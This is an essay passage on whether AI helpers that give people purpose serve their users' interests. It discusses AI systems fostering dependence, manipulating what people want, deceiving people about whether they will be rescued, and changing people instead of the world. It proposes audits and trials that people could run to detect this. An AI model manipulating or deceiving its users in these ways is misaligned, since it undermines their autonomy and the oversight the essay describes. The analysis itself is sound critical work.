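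Amodei is more hopeful about purpose in general. He calls it "a matter of attitude" and thinks people can find it in stories and projects they love once they stop tying their self-worth to their economic value. That may be true of people who run their own projects, but the man in this example no longer runs his.

### Whose interests the helper serves

Amodei expects such harms to come from ordinary business incentives and from deals that people have, at least nominally, accepted. A company that charges by the month loses a customer when he finds a purpose and no longer needs the service. Human therapists have a similar incentive, but professional rules restrain them, and many have a waiting list. A company that can serve millions of people at once doesn't need to free up a place. If it trains its system on whatever keeps users coming back, the system may learn to encourage attachment even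 if nobody planned it. In the four-week trial, heavier users of ChatGPT became more dependent on it, although the trial couldn't show that heavy use was the cause.

Restoring someone's purpose also takes much the same knowledge as manipulating them. To help the translator, an AI has to learn what he will find hard to resist. It could use that knowledge to lead him to a dictionary of his grandmother's dialect, or to an expensive subscription or a political party. Amodei wonders whether a powerful AI might invent a religion and convert millions of people to it.

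The danger would remain even without a profit motive. The Minds in Banks's novels have no shareholders, but *The Culture novels as a dystopia* argues that they must be controlling the human population. The Culture has roughly a hundred thousand times as many people as today's Earth, drawn from several species, yet hardly anyone in it threatens the social order. The essay suggests that the Minds might use extremely subtle propaganda or, more likely, genetic changes. The lack of rebels may only mean that Banks didn't need more of them for his plots. Still, an AI trying to make people content could change the people instead of the world, and that might often be easier.

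Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than its warnings, but Amodei offers only a brief remedy on this subject. He wants to make sure that AI models serve their users' long-term interests in a way that thoughtful people would endorse. He mentions improving Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave. This would help if it worked. But users can't easily tell whether it has worked, and Anthropic earns money when they use Claude, so they would need more evidence than the company's word.

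Competition makes restraint harder to keep up. Cordasco and Véliz point out that society might be better off with machines designed to work alongside people, while any single company may find it cheaper to do without the people. A developer whose AI held back from taking over would face similar pressure if rivals offered one that didn't.

### Conditions that people could check

An AI's help would leave a person's agency intact only if they could stop using it and carry on. Researchers could check this fairly easily by asking a random half of its users to go without it for a month and seeing whether they kept up what they had been doing. They could also test both groups on unaided tasks before and after the month, to find out whether people were becoming more or less capable. To be free to leave, people also need an alternative, such as another provider or a circle of friends, and an income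 that the provider doesn't control.

An outside auditor can also find out whether a company earns more when people use its system for longer, and whether it trains the system to keep them using it. Charging a fixed fee would give the company less reason to encourage attachment. Public ownership might do the same, but a government may have its own reasons for wanting contented citizens who don't protest.

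People's efforts would also have to affect what happened. Testers could check this by giving the system simulated users who differed only in how hard they tried. If they all got the same results, the AI would be doing what the $250 gift did. This test could work for an AI that helps people study or run a business, but not for a person's whole life, because nobody can live it twice to compare the results.

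It would be even harder to know whether an AI would keep a promise of restraint when somebody was about to lose everything. Yudkowsky considers having the AI pretend that no help will come, but notes that this "didn't work too well" for the central bankers Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke. He thinks a superintelligence might deceive people more successfully, but that people want to steer their own lives, not just believe they do. If the AI told the truth, people would know that a kind AI might rescue them after all.

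The AI would also have to be open about any attempt to influence what people want. Avoiding direct changes to the brain would help, because people would keep the judgement they need to object. Independent experts could read the system's instructions, and researchers could compare the aims that people adopted when using different versions. The comparison would show whether users of one version took up far more activities that made money for the company, but it would detect only changes that many people had in common. An AI that led each person to a different aim, chosen to suit them, might leave no pattern. Somebody would have to discover how the translator came to start his dictionary before people could tell him and ask whether he would keep it.
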